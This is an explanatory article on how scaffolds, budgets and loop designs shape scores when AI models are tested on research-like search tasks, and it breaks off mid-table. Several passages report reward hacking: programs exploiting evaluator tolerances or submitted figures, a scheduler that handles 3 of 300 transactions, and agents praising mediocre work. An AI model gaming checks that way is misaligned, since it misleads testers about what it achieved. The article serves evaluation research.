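# Testing AI models as open-ended research agents or inside fixed loops: what each measures

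## What a fixed loop and an open-ended agent leave to the model

To evaluate an AI model, a tester gives it a task and scores what it produces. When the task resembles research, such as finding a faster algorithm or explaining an odd experimental result, the tester must also decide how much of the work to leave to the model. In a fixed loop, a set procedure shows the model a problem and a few earlier attempts, prompts it for a better attempt, scores the answer and repeats. An open-ended agent instead gets a goal, a computer and a spending limit, and organises the work itself. The model makes very different decisions in the two setups, so the scores are evidence of different abilities.

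### The parts of a test

A language model takes in text and produces more text, so it needs tool calls to open a file or run a program. In a tool call, the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a command for a computer to run. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. The scaffold is all the software around the model that prompts it, gives it tools, manages its memory and decides when it stops. Many writers call it a harness, which is easy to confuse with an evaluation harness, the software that puts a whole agent through a set of test tasks. A scaffold can be very small. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents. The smallest, mini-swe-agent, has roughly 100 lines: a loop, one tool (a command line), a list of past messages, and limits on cost and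 steps.

An evaluator program is code that automatically scores a submitted solution. A run is one complete attempt at a task, and the budget is the limit on a run, which a tester may set in money, hours, submissions, calls to the model or tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). Results vary between runs of the same setup. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, shows that a system that succeeds in 75% of its runs will succeed in all of three runs only about 42% of the time. The same system will succeed at least once in three runs about 98% of the time, so publishing only the best run can make an unreliable system look nearly perfect.

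### From fixed to free

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* divides systems built on language models into workflows, which follow a path programmers coded in advance, and agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use. Real systems range between the two. For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents to see whether the user, the scaffold or the model controls each one. The user controls one system, picking every file the model sees. The scaffold controls two, calling the model at fixed points. The model controls nine, selecting tools and steering the exploration. In the last, a hybrid, the model chooses tools within each stage and the scaffold controls when to move to the next. Rombaut calls this difference in control "arguably the most fundamental architectural distinction" among these systems.

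For a tester it helps to split that question into four.

| Design | Who frames the problem | Who chooses the next step | Who judges the result | Who stops the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | The tester | Nobody; there is one step | The evaluator program or a person | The scaffold, after one answer |
| Fixed pipeline | The tester and the scaffold's designer | The designer, in advance | A rule, such as a vote | The scaffold, after the last stage |
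| Fixed loop | The tester | A selection rule | The evaluator program, after every candidate | The scaffold, at the end of the budget |
| Act-and-observe agent | The tester | The model, within the tools on offer | The model on the way, the evaluator program at the end | The model, or a step limit |
| Agent with planning roles | The tester, then a planning model that divides the work | The planning model, within roles the designer chose | A reviewing role on the way, the evaluator program at the end | The planning model, or a limit |
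| Goal and budget only | The model, within the goal | The model | The model on the way, people or an evaluator program at the end | The model, or the budget |

Agentless, one of the two scaffold-driven systems in Rombaut's study, is a fixed pipeline for repairing software bugs. Its early stages narrow the search from files to functions to lines. The model then writes about 20 candidate repairs independently, and a majority vote selects one. Results never feed back into an earlier stage, as they do in a fixed loop. In a fixed loop, rules written before the run determine what the model sees at each step, and the model supplies one kind of output, such as the next candidate program. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-search system.

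*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the act-and-observe agent its standard form. The model answered questions with the help of Wikipedia by repeatedly writing a thought, which changed nothing outside the text, then writing an action and reading the observation that came back. It could search for a page, look up a phrase on the page or finish with an answer, so it decided when to stop, although the scaffold cut off the attempt after seven steps on one set of questions and five on the other. With this freedom, the model got 27.4% right on questions that combine several facts, against 29.4% when it reasoned step by step without tools. On fact-checking it did better with the tools, 60.9% against 56.3%. The researchers read a sample of failures by hand and attributed 47% of ReAct's to faulty reasoning, which included getting stuck in repetition, compared with 16% for reasoning without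 tools.

Those early scores also depended partly on human work. Yao and colleagues wrote worked examples for the model to imitate, and *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed the method's success at planning tasks to how closely such examples resembled the test problems. The criticism concerns models of that period and that style of prompting. The cycle itself is still in use, and seven of the 13 agents in Rombaut's study have it as their main loop.

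In an agent with planning roles, several models, or several copies of one model, work on the same task. In the version Anthropic calls orchestrator-workers, a central model breaks up the task, hands the pieces to other models and combines their results. Using more models does not always give them more freedom. A designer who sets the roles in advance, such as architect, engineer and tester, has already decided how to divide the work.

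An open-ended agent is a model that is given a goal, tools and a budget and decides for itself what to read, try, measure and abandon. Its software may be no more elaborate than ReAct's. Anthropic notes that agents are typically just models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". How open-ended an agent is depends mostly on how much the task statement, tools and budget leave for the model to decide. Models are known to be weak at one of these decisions, judging their own progress. Engineers at Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work confidently even when a human observer would call it mediocre, so an agent that must judge its own progress may stop too early.

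### Packing circles in three designs

A geometry problem illustrates the differences. The task is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Under the rules in *CodeEvolve* (2025), a circle with centre (x, y) and radius r must satisfy r ≤ x ≤ 1 − r and r ≤ y ≤ 1 − r, which keeps it inside the square, and the centres of any two circles must be at least the sum of their radii apart. The evaluator program in *EvoAlloc* (2026) checks both conditions, computes the radii and returns the total. The best known total is 2.635983085, according to *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026); AlphaEvolve reached 2.635862756.

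In a fixed loop, people do a good deal of the work before the model starts. The prompt in *Helix* (2026) gives the model AlphaEvolve's total as a reference point and adds geometric advice: hexagonal patterns are dense, the edges of the square disturb them, and circles of different sizes use the space better. People supply a first program too. The one in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) sets a ring of 8 circles inside a ring of 16. From there the loop runs by rule, and Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, reduce it to a few lines:

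1. A rule selects an earlier program. A greedy rule always takes the best so far; an island rule keeps several separate populations and draws from one of them, which preserves variety.
2. The scaffold builds a prompt from that program and its score.
3. The model returns a changed program.
4. The evaluator program scores it, and the scaffold stores the result.
5. The cycle repeats until the model has used up its allotted number of calls, C. The scaffold then returns the program with the highest score.

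The experimenter even sets the shape of the search, by choosing T, the number of successive generations, and N, the number of candidates in each. Under the greedy rule, C = T × N. The model decides what to change in the program it is given and how to write the code. This involves real mathematical choices. One program in *EvoAlloc*, for example, tries five kinds of starting layout, moves the centres by simulated annealing (random shifts made more cautiously over time) and then refines the radii. But the model cannot choose which program to build on, try a quick calculation before committing to a change, or rule out an approach. Xing and colleagues saw several runs stall at poor solutions on two related geometry problems, so they added a rule that shifts calls among ten parallel runs towards the more promising ones.

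Suppose a tester gives the same problem to an act-and-observe agent with two tools, one that runs code and one that submits a packing. The model still decides how to place the circles, but it also decides what to run before submitting, whether a low total comes from a bad idea or a bug, which earlier version to go back to, and when to finish. The tester has still defined the problem and may have supplied the hints.

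A model given only a goal and a budget can change how the search works. *Organon* (2026) describes an agent that managed other models as they wrote circle-packing programs. The agent noticed that these models were limiting their programs to 20 seconds although the evaluator allowed about 360, so it gave them an explicit time budget. Four candidates then ran over the limit, and one broke a part of the program that had to stay fixed. In response, the agent spelled out the evaluation rules and added a check with one attempt at repair. When that attempt went to cosmetic differences in four of seven candidates, the agent replaced the repairing model with a few lines of ordinary code. Its next version contained a bug that ended one of the search calls. A fixed loop would not have let the model discover the unused time or introduce that bug.

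All three designs use the same circle-packing problem, but each leaves more decisions to the model than the one before. Open-ended reasoning means making the decisions that a fixed loop usually takes away from the model, such as how to frame the problem, which strategy to choose, how to judge evidence, when to change course and when to stop. Circle packing exercises some of these more than others. Even the freest agent has little framing to do, because the objective is a single agreed number.

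### Why a score belongs to the whole setup

The only information a language model has from earlier calls is what the scaffold includes in its input. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) bases its argument on this fact. Because the scaffold also filters tool output and controls whether the model can retry after an error, the paper treats recovery from mistakes as a property of the scaffold, not the model. That goes too far for an agent that keeps its own notes and decides when to retry, but the scaffold still affects results. The paper cites results on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, where Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% under a standard scaffold and 55.4% under Anthropic's own product, Claude Code. Under the standard scaffold, the highest and lowest scores among six leading models were only 4.9 percentage points apart.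 The figures come from a vendor's leaderboard and compare two scaffolds on just one model, so they show that the effect can be large but provide little evidence of its usual size.

Broader evidence comes from Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, who analysed results from 22 benchmarks. They estimated how far a ranking reflects lasting differences between the things it ranks, on a scale from 0 to 1. For fixed pairs of model and scaffold the reliability ran from 0.935 to 0.994. For models considered apart from any scaffold it ran from 0.148 to 0.841. More tasks cannot close that gap, because with an unlimited number of tasks the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark still cannot exceed

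V(model) ÷ [V(model) + V(model × scaffold) ÷ number of scaffolds]

Here V(model) is the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between models, and V(model × scaffold) is the variation that arises because some scaffolds suit some models better. In these data, adding any number of tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. Most of the individual benchmarks described had only two or three scaffolds, so the estimate of the scaffold effect on any one of them is rough.

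Scores also depend on the budget. Xing and colleagues found that published budgets for circle packing alone ranged from about 150 model calls in one system to 204,800 candidate programs in a single run of another, and that most of the published results were the best of an unstated number of runs. They also showed that a change to the scaffold alone can raise scores. With the same model, prompt and evaluator program, their rule for shifting calls between runs raised average scores by 12.3% over the strongest island-based system. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) adds that tool permissions, retry limits and completion criteria affect scores too.

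Small changes in the task also matter. Most circle-packing systems search for one arrangement of 26 circles. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* instead had the agent write a general solver using 37 odd numbers of circles, from 27 to 99, and tested each solver on 38 even numbers the agent had not seen. These were held-out tasks, which nobody had used while developing the scaffold or the solution. The solvers still matched the records for 26 and 32 circles, which is evidence of a good method, whereas a record at one size might come from a single lucky search. A score therefore describes a model, a scaffold, a task and a budget together, and a claim about the model alone needs further argument.

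### Lower bounds and what breaks them

Testers often make that argument by treating a score as a lower bound. If a model solved 40% of a set of tasks with a crude scaffold, it can solve at least that many, and it might solve more with a better prompt or a larger budget. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model scored and what it could have scored with a better setup. Nobody can measure the whole gap because nobody knows the best possible setup. If a second scaffold does better, the improvement shows only the gap's minimum size. Very low scores are especially suspect. Anthropic says that for leading models, a success rate of zero over many trials is "most often a signal of a broken task, not an incapable agent".

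A score is a lower bound on the model's ability only if the model earned it by doing the task. Reward hacking, which is raising the score without doing what the tester wanted it to measure, makes the score an overestimate. For example, a circle-packing evaluator might allow tiny overlaps to account for rounding. A program could then raise its score by enlarging every circle to the limit of that tolerance, without finding a better packing. To guard against this, the experiments in *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) hide the evaluator's source code from every method by default. This makes a flaw harder to find, but a search that submits thousands of candidates may still find it by accident.

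Even without cheating, scores can mislead if a test has poor construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability people say it measures. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found this problem in their own benchmark, in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. Two leading models each scored 97.5, while a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the records, which left the models almost nothing to decide. The scoring program checked the form of the submission but never compared it with the true records, so invented data earned the same 0.987 as correct data. When the researchers handed the decisions back to the models and scored the answers against the true records, eight models that had looked alike scored from zero to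 0.974. In a trial with seven of the models, neither change was enough on its own.

They conclude from this case that, for every design in the range, a claim about a model's ability makes sense only if the scaffold leaves the model all the decisions the claim is about. A circle-packing score from a fixed loop can support a claim that a model improves programs well, but not that it plans research well, because the model didn't do the planning.

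### The case for each design

One argument for fixed loops is control. Xing and colleagues, using small open models on a single graphics processor, kept the evaluator program, the prompt and the starting program constant and ran each setting ten times, so they could trace a difference in score to what they had varied. Anthropic describes predefined workflows as predictable and consistent on well-defined tasks, and warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. These are strong reasons to use a fixed loop for a tester who wants to compare many models cheaply and wants others to be able to repeat the work. However, Zhang, Xu and colleagues observe that any standard scaffold embeds design choices that suit some models better than others, so a ranking made with one scaffold may not hold for another.

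Open-ended agents suit research. Anthropic recommends agents for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps or write down the path in advance, which describes research almost by definition. An open-ended test also leaves more room for models to differ. In *Where Autonomy Belongs*, a general-purpose coding agent proposes the candidate programs, and on a signal-processing task the system scored 0.7329 with one model and 0.8313 with another. The paper lists this dependence on the model as a limitation, and it is one for anyone who wants a dependable tool, but it is useful for measuring models.

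Failures are harder to explain in an open-ended test than in a fixed loop. When the weakest models in the trade-records benchmark scored zero with full control, they might have made bad decisions about the faulty data service, or they might have failed to copy out a long list of records. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with a halfway design, in which the scaffold handled the copying and the model chose only whether to retry a failed request or skip it. No model chose to skip in 120 attempts. Because the choice never varied, there was nothing to measure, and more runs would not have helped.

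## Fixed search loops compared with simple sampling

Because a fixed loop holds so much constant, testers can also use it to measure how much the loop adds to a score. They keep the model, the problem and the budget, replace the elaborate rules for choosing earlier programs with very simple ones, and compare the results. Several groups tried this in 2026, and on most problems the results got slightly worse or no worse. The choice of model and the work people had done before the search began mattered more.

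### How FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve work

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, set the pattern for fixed search loops. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used it on the cap set problem. The goal is to find the largest set of vectors of length n, with entries 0, 1 or 2, in which no three add up to zero modulo 3. People wrote the evaluator program and most of the solver, which starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority vector that does not break the rule. The model wrote only the priority function, the short piece of code that gives each vector its priority.

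In each round, the scaffold picks one of several populations of stored programs and draws two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code. It puts the weaker one in the prompt as version 0, then the stronger one as version 1, then the opening line of a version 2. The model writes the rest. The evaluator program runs the result and discards it if it takes too long, uses too much memory or produces an invalid set. Otherwise the scaffold stores it with its score. Periodically, the scaffold deletes the worse half of the populations and restarts each from a copy of a strong program in a surviving one. FunSearch used on the order of a million samples to find a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, larger than any known before.

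Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a successor that uses the company's Gemini models and can work on code in any programming language. Its cycle is much the same. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the scaffold also draws on a pool of prompts and stores only top-ranked correct programs. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so most of the evidence below concerns *OpenEvolve* (2025), an open-source version that outsiders can run and inspect, and its relatives.

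In these systems, an archive is the store of scored programs that the loop picks from. Islands, used in FunSearch, are separate populations of programs. MAP-Elites sorts programs into a grid by traits such as length and complexity and keeps the best in each cell, so an unusual program can stay in the grid despite a mediocre score. Tree search treats each program as a branching point and each edit to it as a branch. It weighs how well a branch has done against how often the loop has tried it.

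Newer loops add more mechanisms. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. ShinkaEvolve rejects candidates that are not novel enough and routes its requests among several models. EvoX changes its own search strategy during the run.

### Thirty loops against a greedy rule

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, dismantled OpenEvolve and the search part of another system, TTT-Discover, and rebuilt them one component at a time. They started from a greedy rule. Let H_t be the set of all programs the loop has scored by step t, and let S(x) be the score of program x. The greedy rule always builds on the best program so far:

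p_t = argmax S(x), over all x in H_t

Here p_t is the parent, the program that the model edits at step t. The other loops choose it differently.

| Rule | Parent at step t |
|---|---|
| Greedy | The program with the highest S(x) |
| Top-K archive | A random draw from the K highest-scoring programs |
| Exploration | With probability ε, a random draw from all of H_t; otherwise as above |
| Tree search (UCT) | The program with the highest Q(x) + c × √[log(n_parent + 1) ÷ (1 + n_x)] |
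| Tree search (PUCT) | The program with the highest Q(x) + c × P(x) × √(1 + t) ÷ (1 + n_x) |

Q(x) is the best score among program x and its descendants, n_x is the number of times the loop has already built on x, and n_parent is the same count for x's parent. The constant c sets how much weight exploration gets. In both formulas, the second term shrinks as the loop returns to the same program, which steers the search towards programs it has built on less. P(x) makes that term larger for higher-ranked programs. The full OpenEvolve recipe adds islands and shows the model extra programs from a MAP-Elites grid as inspiration.

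The researchers tested 30 loops on 12 model-problem pairs, using more than 3.1 million model calls. The problems were circle packing, the Heilbronn problem (placing points in a triangle to maximize the area of the smallest triangle formed by any three of them) and a problem about a function's convolution with itself. Every loop had the same number of calls on a given pair. Each run had 1,600 calls for the two small Qwen models, 320 for GPT-OSS-20B and 160 for GPT-OSS-120B. The models had between 3 and 120 billion parameters, and none was a frontier model.

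For each loop and pair, Gupta and colleagues took the best score from five runs, T_h = max(s_1, …, s_5), and estimated how often the greedy rule would do as well by luck. From a pool of 100 greedy runs (30 for the GPT-OSS models) they drew five at random, with replacement, and noted the best. They repeated this R = 100,000 times and computed

p = (1 + the number of draws whose best score is at least T_h) ÷ (R + 1)

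They counted p below 0.05 as significant, which is a demanding standard with pools of this size. If a share q of the greedy runs score at least T_h, p is about 1 − (1 − q)^5, which stays below 0.05 only when q is roughly 1% or less. A loop therefore passes only if at most one greedy run did as well in a pool of 100, or none did in a pool of 30. For example, a loop with 30% exploration reached 0.8727 on circle packing with the smallest model and just passed, at p = 0.049.

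Some loops passed on some pairs and did badly on others. To see whether any loop was better overall, Gupta and colleagues calculated how often, across resamples, each loop's best-of-five scores beat the greedy rule's on at least seven of the 12 pairs. The top loop, the greedy rule with 20% exploration, did so in 91.4% of resamples. Its p-value was 0.023 on its own but 0.678 after correction for the number of loops tested, so they found no loop that was reliably better than the greedy rule. Complete OpenEvolve-style loops came last of the 30, at 3.3%, but this ranking is also uncertain, because there were five runs per pair and one loop would rank last even if all were equally good.

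Scores halfway through a run correlated strongly with final scores, so the researchers simulated a simple adaptive policy that starts 12 loops at once and cuts them to five, two and then one as the run goes on. On the same total budget, this policy averaged 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five greedy runs and 82.49% for five runs of a loop picked at random.

The greedy rule is a serious competitor to AlphaEvolve on some problems, but not all. Gupta and colleagues' results alone can't show this because none of their loops matched AlphaEvolve's scores, as Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) point out in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*. Beck and colleagues ran the greedy rule with 512 candidates per step and GPT-OSS-20B. In under five hours, it matched the best known total for circle packing, which is slightly higher than AlphaEvolve's. On a problem about sums and differences of sets, the same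 method with a different model reached 1.1095, compared with AlphaEvolve's 1.1584.

### Sampling without selection

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, went further and dropped selection by score. In their first baseline, they gave a model the same prompt up to 2,000 times and kept the best program. In the second, they requested 20 programs, then showed the model three random ones that ran without error, with their results, and requested 20 more. They restarted the process after ten such generations.

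They compared both baselines with ShinkaEvolve on nine mathematical problems from AlphaEvolve's original set, using Gemini 2.5 models and spending $20 per method on each problem. Plain repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the version that shows earlier programs did so on six. ShinkaEvolve scored slightly higher on circle packing, with 2.63598 against 2.63590 and 2.632 for the baselines. All three methods fell far short of AlphaEvolve on the kissing number in 11 dimensions, which is the number of equal spheres that can touch a central one. AlphaEvolve reached 593 and the others between 402 and 438, although AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget. Because the experiments were expensive, ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so a single win or loss could be luck. ShinkaEvolve was probably run properly, however, since researchers at Sakana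 AI, which built it, helped with the runs.

Most earlier comparisons did not require equal spending. Developers usually give a loop and its sampling baseline the same number of candidate programs, but a loop's prompts contain earlier programs, which makes each call longer. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured the difference on 600 recorded runs of OpenEvolve, EvoX and a third loop, AdaEvolve, all with GPT-5 mini. Each candidate from a loop used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while each independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. Comparisons with equal numbers of programs had therefore given the loops about six times as much computation.

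With equal tokens and with cheating programs excluded, the loops' advantage over independent sampling was 5% or less on 12 of 15 combinations of loop and task, and sampling was marginally ahead on one of those 12. The other three were all on the Heilbronn problem, where the loops won by 23 to 28%. The loops' advantage would probably grow with more money, because sampling had nearly levelled off at the cutoff while the loops were still improving.

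The Heilbronn result is also consistent with the $20 experiment, where plain sampling reached 0.0334 and ShinkaEvolve reached 0.0356, but the baseline that showed the model random earlier programs reached 0.0365, the same as AlphaEvolve. Letting the model build on earlier programs seems to help on this problem, but elaborate rules for choosing them do not seem necessary.

How these searches proceed may help explain why. In 121 runs of four loops, Pelleriti and colleagues found that the best program on a mathematical problem typically had a chain of only six ancestors after 100 iterations, so most candidates contributed nothing to it. A better rule for choosing parents cannot help much when most edits do not contribute to the best program. The most common kind of edit adjusted numerical settings, and about 30% of the lines that models added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier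 in the same run.

One elaborate loop can still be better than another. *CodeEvolve*, another open-source loop, outperformed both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets. However, that comparison included only complex systems, so it cannot show whether the complexity was worthwhile.

### How repeated runs change the ranking

Identical setups can give very different scores. In Gupta and colleagues' pool of 100 greedy runs with Qwen3-4B on the Heilbronn problem, the average score was 0.32 and the best was 0.88. GPT-OSS-20B's 30 runs on the convolution problem split into a low-scoring group and a high-scoring group, apparently because of one early choice. All nine final programs with a learning rate (the size of each optimisation step) of at least 0.1 were in the high group, while most of those with lower rates were in the low group. A study with only one run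 per loop could not have distinguished this chance variation from a real difference between the loops.

Which loop scores best can depend on the number of runs. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, September 2026) reports results from 40 runs each of OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, with 200 iterations per run. The paper calculates the expected score from doing k runs and keeping the best. The results for two of its tasks follow, and higher scores are better on both. One of the tasks, Cloudcast, involves sending data cheaply between computing centres.

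| Loop | Cloudcast, 1 run (× 1,000) | Cloudcast, 40 runs (× 1,000) | Heilbronn, 1 run (× 100) | Heilbronn, 40 runs (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 | 2.955 | 3.523 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 | 2.931 | 3.388 |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 | 3.039 | 3.498 |

On Cloudcast, EvoX ranks last with one run and first with forty. The one-run figure is an average, while the forty-run figure is the best of the forty results, so a loop with erratic results can rank low on the first and high on the second. A user who can pay for only one run should prefer AdaEvolve, and a user trying to set a record may prefer EvoX.

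But the best of many runs is also the most likely to involve cheating. In their token study the following month, Oved and colleagues found that Cloudcast's evaluator program calculated costs from figures the candidate submitted, and that a program exploiting this had topped EvoX's results. Removing it cut EvoX's advantage over independent sampling from 8% to 5%, level with AdaEvolve's. Part of the large reversal on Cloudcast may therefore be an artefact. The Heilbronn reversal is much smaller but more trustworthy, because that task's evaluator program checks outputs properly. On a third task, scheduling database transactions, AdaEvolve's best program scored more than four times as high as any legitimate one by scheduling only three of 300 transactions. Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs produced this exploit, so a study with one or three runs would probably have missed both the false record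 and the flaw in the test.

Noisy scoring causes a related problem. Gideoni and colleagues also had several methods search for a scaffold that answers questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, and scored every candidate on just 90 answers. The winning scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than ten points on the next year's questions, because the search had picked scaffolds that were partly lucky on those 90 answers. The accuracy of a plain majority vote over repeated answers fell by only about five points, and the vote beat all the winning scaffolds.

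### What people contribute to the score

The default ShinkaEvolve prompt for circle packing contains expert hints like those in the *Helix* prompt and suggests optimisation routines to try. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this prompt and three times with a minimal one. It found the known bound in all three runs with the default prompt and in one of the three with the minimal prompt. Six runs are weak evidence, because if the prompt made no difference and the four successes were spread randomly across the six runs, all three runs with the default prompt would still succeed one time in five.

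Other experiments suggest that the effect of advice varies. The same hints made both simple baselines worse at circle packing. Beck and colleagues' greedy search packed circles just as well without the starting program and the advice, but it did clearly worse on Erdős' minimum overlap problem without the starting program. So comparing two systems that were given different prompts is unfair, and even a shared prompt may suit one of them better.

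A human reformulation had a larger and more consistent effect. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which represents the function as a mixture of waves. Each has a distance from zero beyond which its values stay non-negative, and the problem is to find how small the product of the two distances can be. Any suitable function gives an upper bound on the smallest possible product, and smaller upper bounds are better. Earlier mathematicians had reached 0.3523 with functions built from four standard terms. AlphaEvolve kept that formulation and reached 0.3521, as did ShinkaEvolve and both baselines.

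Gideoni and colleagues then rescaled the terms to avoid numerical errors and allowed eight of them instead of four. With the same $20 budget, all three methods they ran reached 0.3482. The reformulation improved the bound roughly twenty times as much as the searches had. More searching with the original formulation could not have reached this bound, because the evaluator program accepted only the coefficients of four-term functions.

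This limits what the scores can show about a model. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would steer it towards valid solutions, although the project description of *OpenEvolve* advertises "No human guidance needed". When people formulate the problem, a good score is little evidence that the model could have done so itself, and no evidence that it couldn't, because the loop doesn't test that step. To find out, a tester would have to give the model more of the work, for instance by letting it direct the search as an agent.

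Defenders of fixed loops can accept all of this and still argue that when every model gets the same formulation, the same earlier programs to start from and the same budget, differences in score reflect the quality of what the models propose. Gupta and colleagues' data support this. With the greedy rule on the Heilbronn problem, the average best-of-five score was 24.5% for Qwen2.5-3B, 56.1% for Qwen3-4B and 91.3% for GPT-OSS-20B, even though GPT-OSS-20B had a fifth as many calls as the other two. No change of loop moved average scores nearly as much.

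The models wrote different kinds of programs for circle packing. Qwen2.5-3B mostly adjusted a ring-shaped template, and Qwen3-4B designed denser patterns of rows. GPT-OSS-20B split the task into choosing centres, calculating the best radii for them and then searching for better centres. This is a modest form of problem framing, and it was visible in the fixed loop because the evaluator program allowed it.

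The reply holds only under certain conditions. The task has to leave room for models to differ, and the convolution problem left little, with all four models' averages between 94% and 97%. The models also need equal budgets. GPT-OSS-120B scored slightly below the smaller GPT-OSS model on the Heilbronn problem, but it had half as many calls, so the scores do not show which model proposes better programs. Finally, a very large number of samples may hide differences between models. Romera-Paredes and colleagues drew about a million samples and found that their results did not depend much on which model they used, provided its training had included enough code.

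## AgentDiscover: the agent directs the search

To check whether fixed loops hide part of a model's ability, a tester can let a coding agent direct the whole search and run both designs on the same tasks. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, October 2026) did this on 24 problems. It compared its system with three of the search loops from the previous section, OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX, and with CORAL, an earlier system in which agents direct the search. AgentDiscover had the best score, or tied for it, on every problem. It is harder to say how much of this lead comes from the agent's control, because AgentDiscover also differs from the loops in other ways.

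### The "bitter lesson" argument

In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton observed that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually overtake methods built on human knowledge. Farahbakhsh and colleagues apply this to search, arguing that a designer who fixes the selection rule before the run assumes they understand the problem better than the model will, and that this assumption becomes less likely to hold as models improve. Models are trained on text about MAP-Elites and tree search, and a coding agent can program either one. A stronger model can improve only the candidates in a fixed loop, but it can also improve the search method if it directs the search.

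Farahbakhsh and colleagues also cite Gupta and colleagues' finding that none of 30 loops reliably beat a greedy rule. That finding weakens the case for elaborate rules, but it gives little support for using agents. If the choice of parent program hardly affects the result, letting an agent choose it should make little difference. Any advantage from using an agent would have to come from other freedoms, such as running experiments before submitting a candidate.

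In *EurekAgent*, Xin, Siow and colleagues (2026) make the related argument that general-purpose coding agents are now capable enough that designers should stop prescribing research workflows and work instead on the agent's environment (its permissions, shared files, budgets and human supervision). They point to ResearchClawBench, a set of 40 research tasks on which Claude Code and Codex, used alone, beat every specialised research system tested. Their own system still has an outer loop. One session prepares the workspace, then in each round one session proposes ideas and up to three others carry them out in parallel.

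EurekAgent's results cannot show what this freedom contributes, because Xin and colleagues compared it with systems that used other models and did not test it with parts removed. Its record for packing 26 circles, 2.635999, is also less impressive than it looks. The evaluator program forgives boundary and overlap errors of up to ε = 0.000001. Subtracting ε/2 from every radius turns any packing it accepts into an exact packing in a square with sides of 1 + ε. If M is the best known exact total, 2.635983, the evaluator would therefore accept a total of

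M(1 + ε) + 26 × ε/2 = 2.635999

without any better arrangement of the circles. The tolerance alone could account for the whole margin over the best known packing.

### How the agent runs the search

AgentDiscover uses an ordinary coding agent, such as Claude Code, in an isolated folder. A graph database stores every idea, candidate program and session, along with links between them, such as which program a candidate descends from. A session goes as follows:

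1. The agent reads a briefing that gives the best score so far and a target, then queries the database for anything else it wants to know.
2. It names an idea, edits the program and runs its own tests and experiments.
3. It predicts the candidate's score and submits the candidate. A server runs the evaluator program where the agent cannot reach it.
4. The server returns the score with a steering message, which gives the distance to the target and the number of candidates left, and advises the agent to change ideas if it is stuck.
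5. The agent starts another candidate or ends the session. Before it ends, it writes a lesson into the database.

The next session begins with a context reset. The new agent can use the database and any tools that earlier agents wrote, but it starts without the previous agent's context, the text a model reads at each call. Resets save money because every call rereads the whole context, which grows during a session. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also argue that a long context anchors the agent to its earlier reasoning. Across their experiments, when a search had stalled for more than five candidates, improvements were more likely and larger after a reset. In one run on Cloudcast, the data-transfer task, every improvement came right after a reset. However, the agent partly chose when to reset, so the stalls where it did may differ from others in ways that also affect the results.

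Between sessions, an optional meta agent reads the transcripts and writes advice for later agents on how to search.

The tester still framed the problem, but the agents directed the search, as their more than 2,500 database queries show. The most frequent kind of query listed each idea with its number of attempts and best score. The agent weighed this information case by case, whereas the tree-search formulas in the previous section combine similar information by a fixed rule. Some queries have no counterpart in a fixed loop. On Erdős' minimum overlap problem, an agent searched past lessons for the names of algorithms, compared the list with the candidates, and found methods that several sessions had recommended but no candidate had tried. On Cloudcast, where variants of one approach filled the top places, an agent looked up the best result from any other approach before deciding whether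 to devote a candidate to one. Queries like these are evidence of open-ended reasoning that the final score does not record.

### Results on the same tasks

The most tightly controlled comparison uses a programming exercise from Anthropic. The task is to speed up a program that walks through a tree on a simulated processor and initially takes 147,734 clock cycles. All five systems used Claude Opus 5 at low reasoning effort, with the same evaluator program. The table gives the lowest cycle count each system had reached after spending a given amount on the model.

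| System | At $25 | At $50 | At $100 | At $118 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDiscover | 1,016 | 976 | 960 | 960 |
| EvoX | 1,225 | 1,153 | 1,098 | 1,098 |
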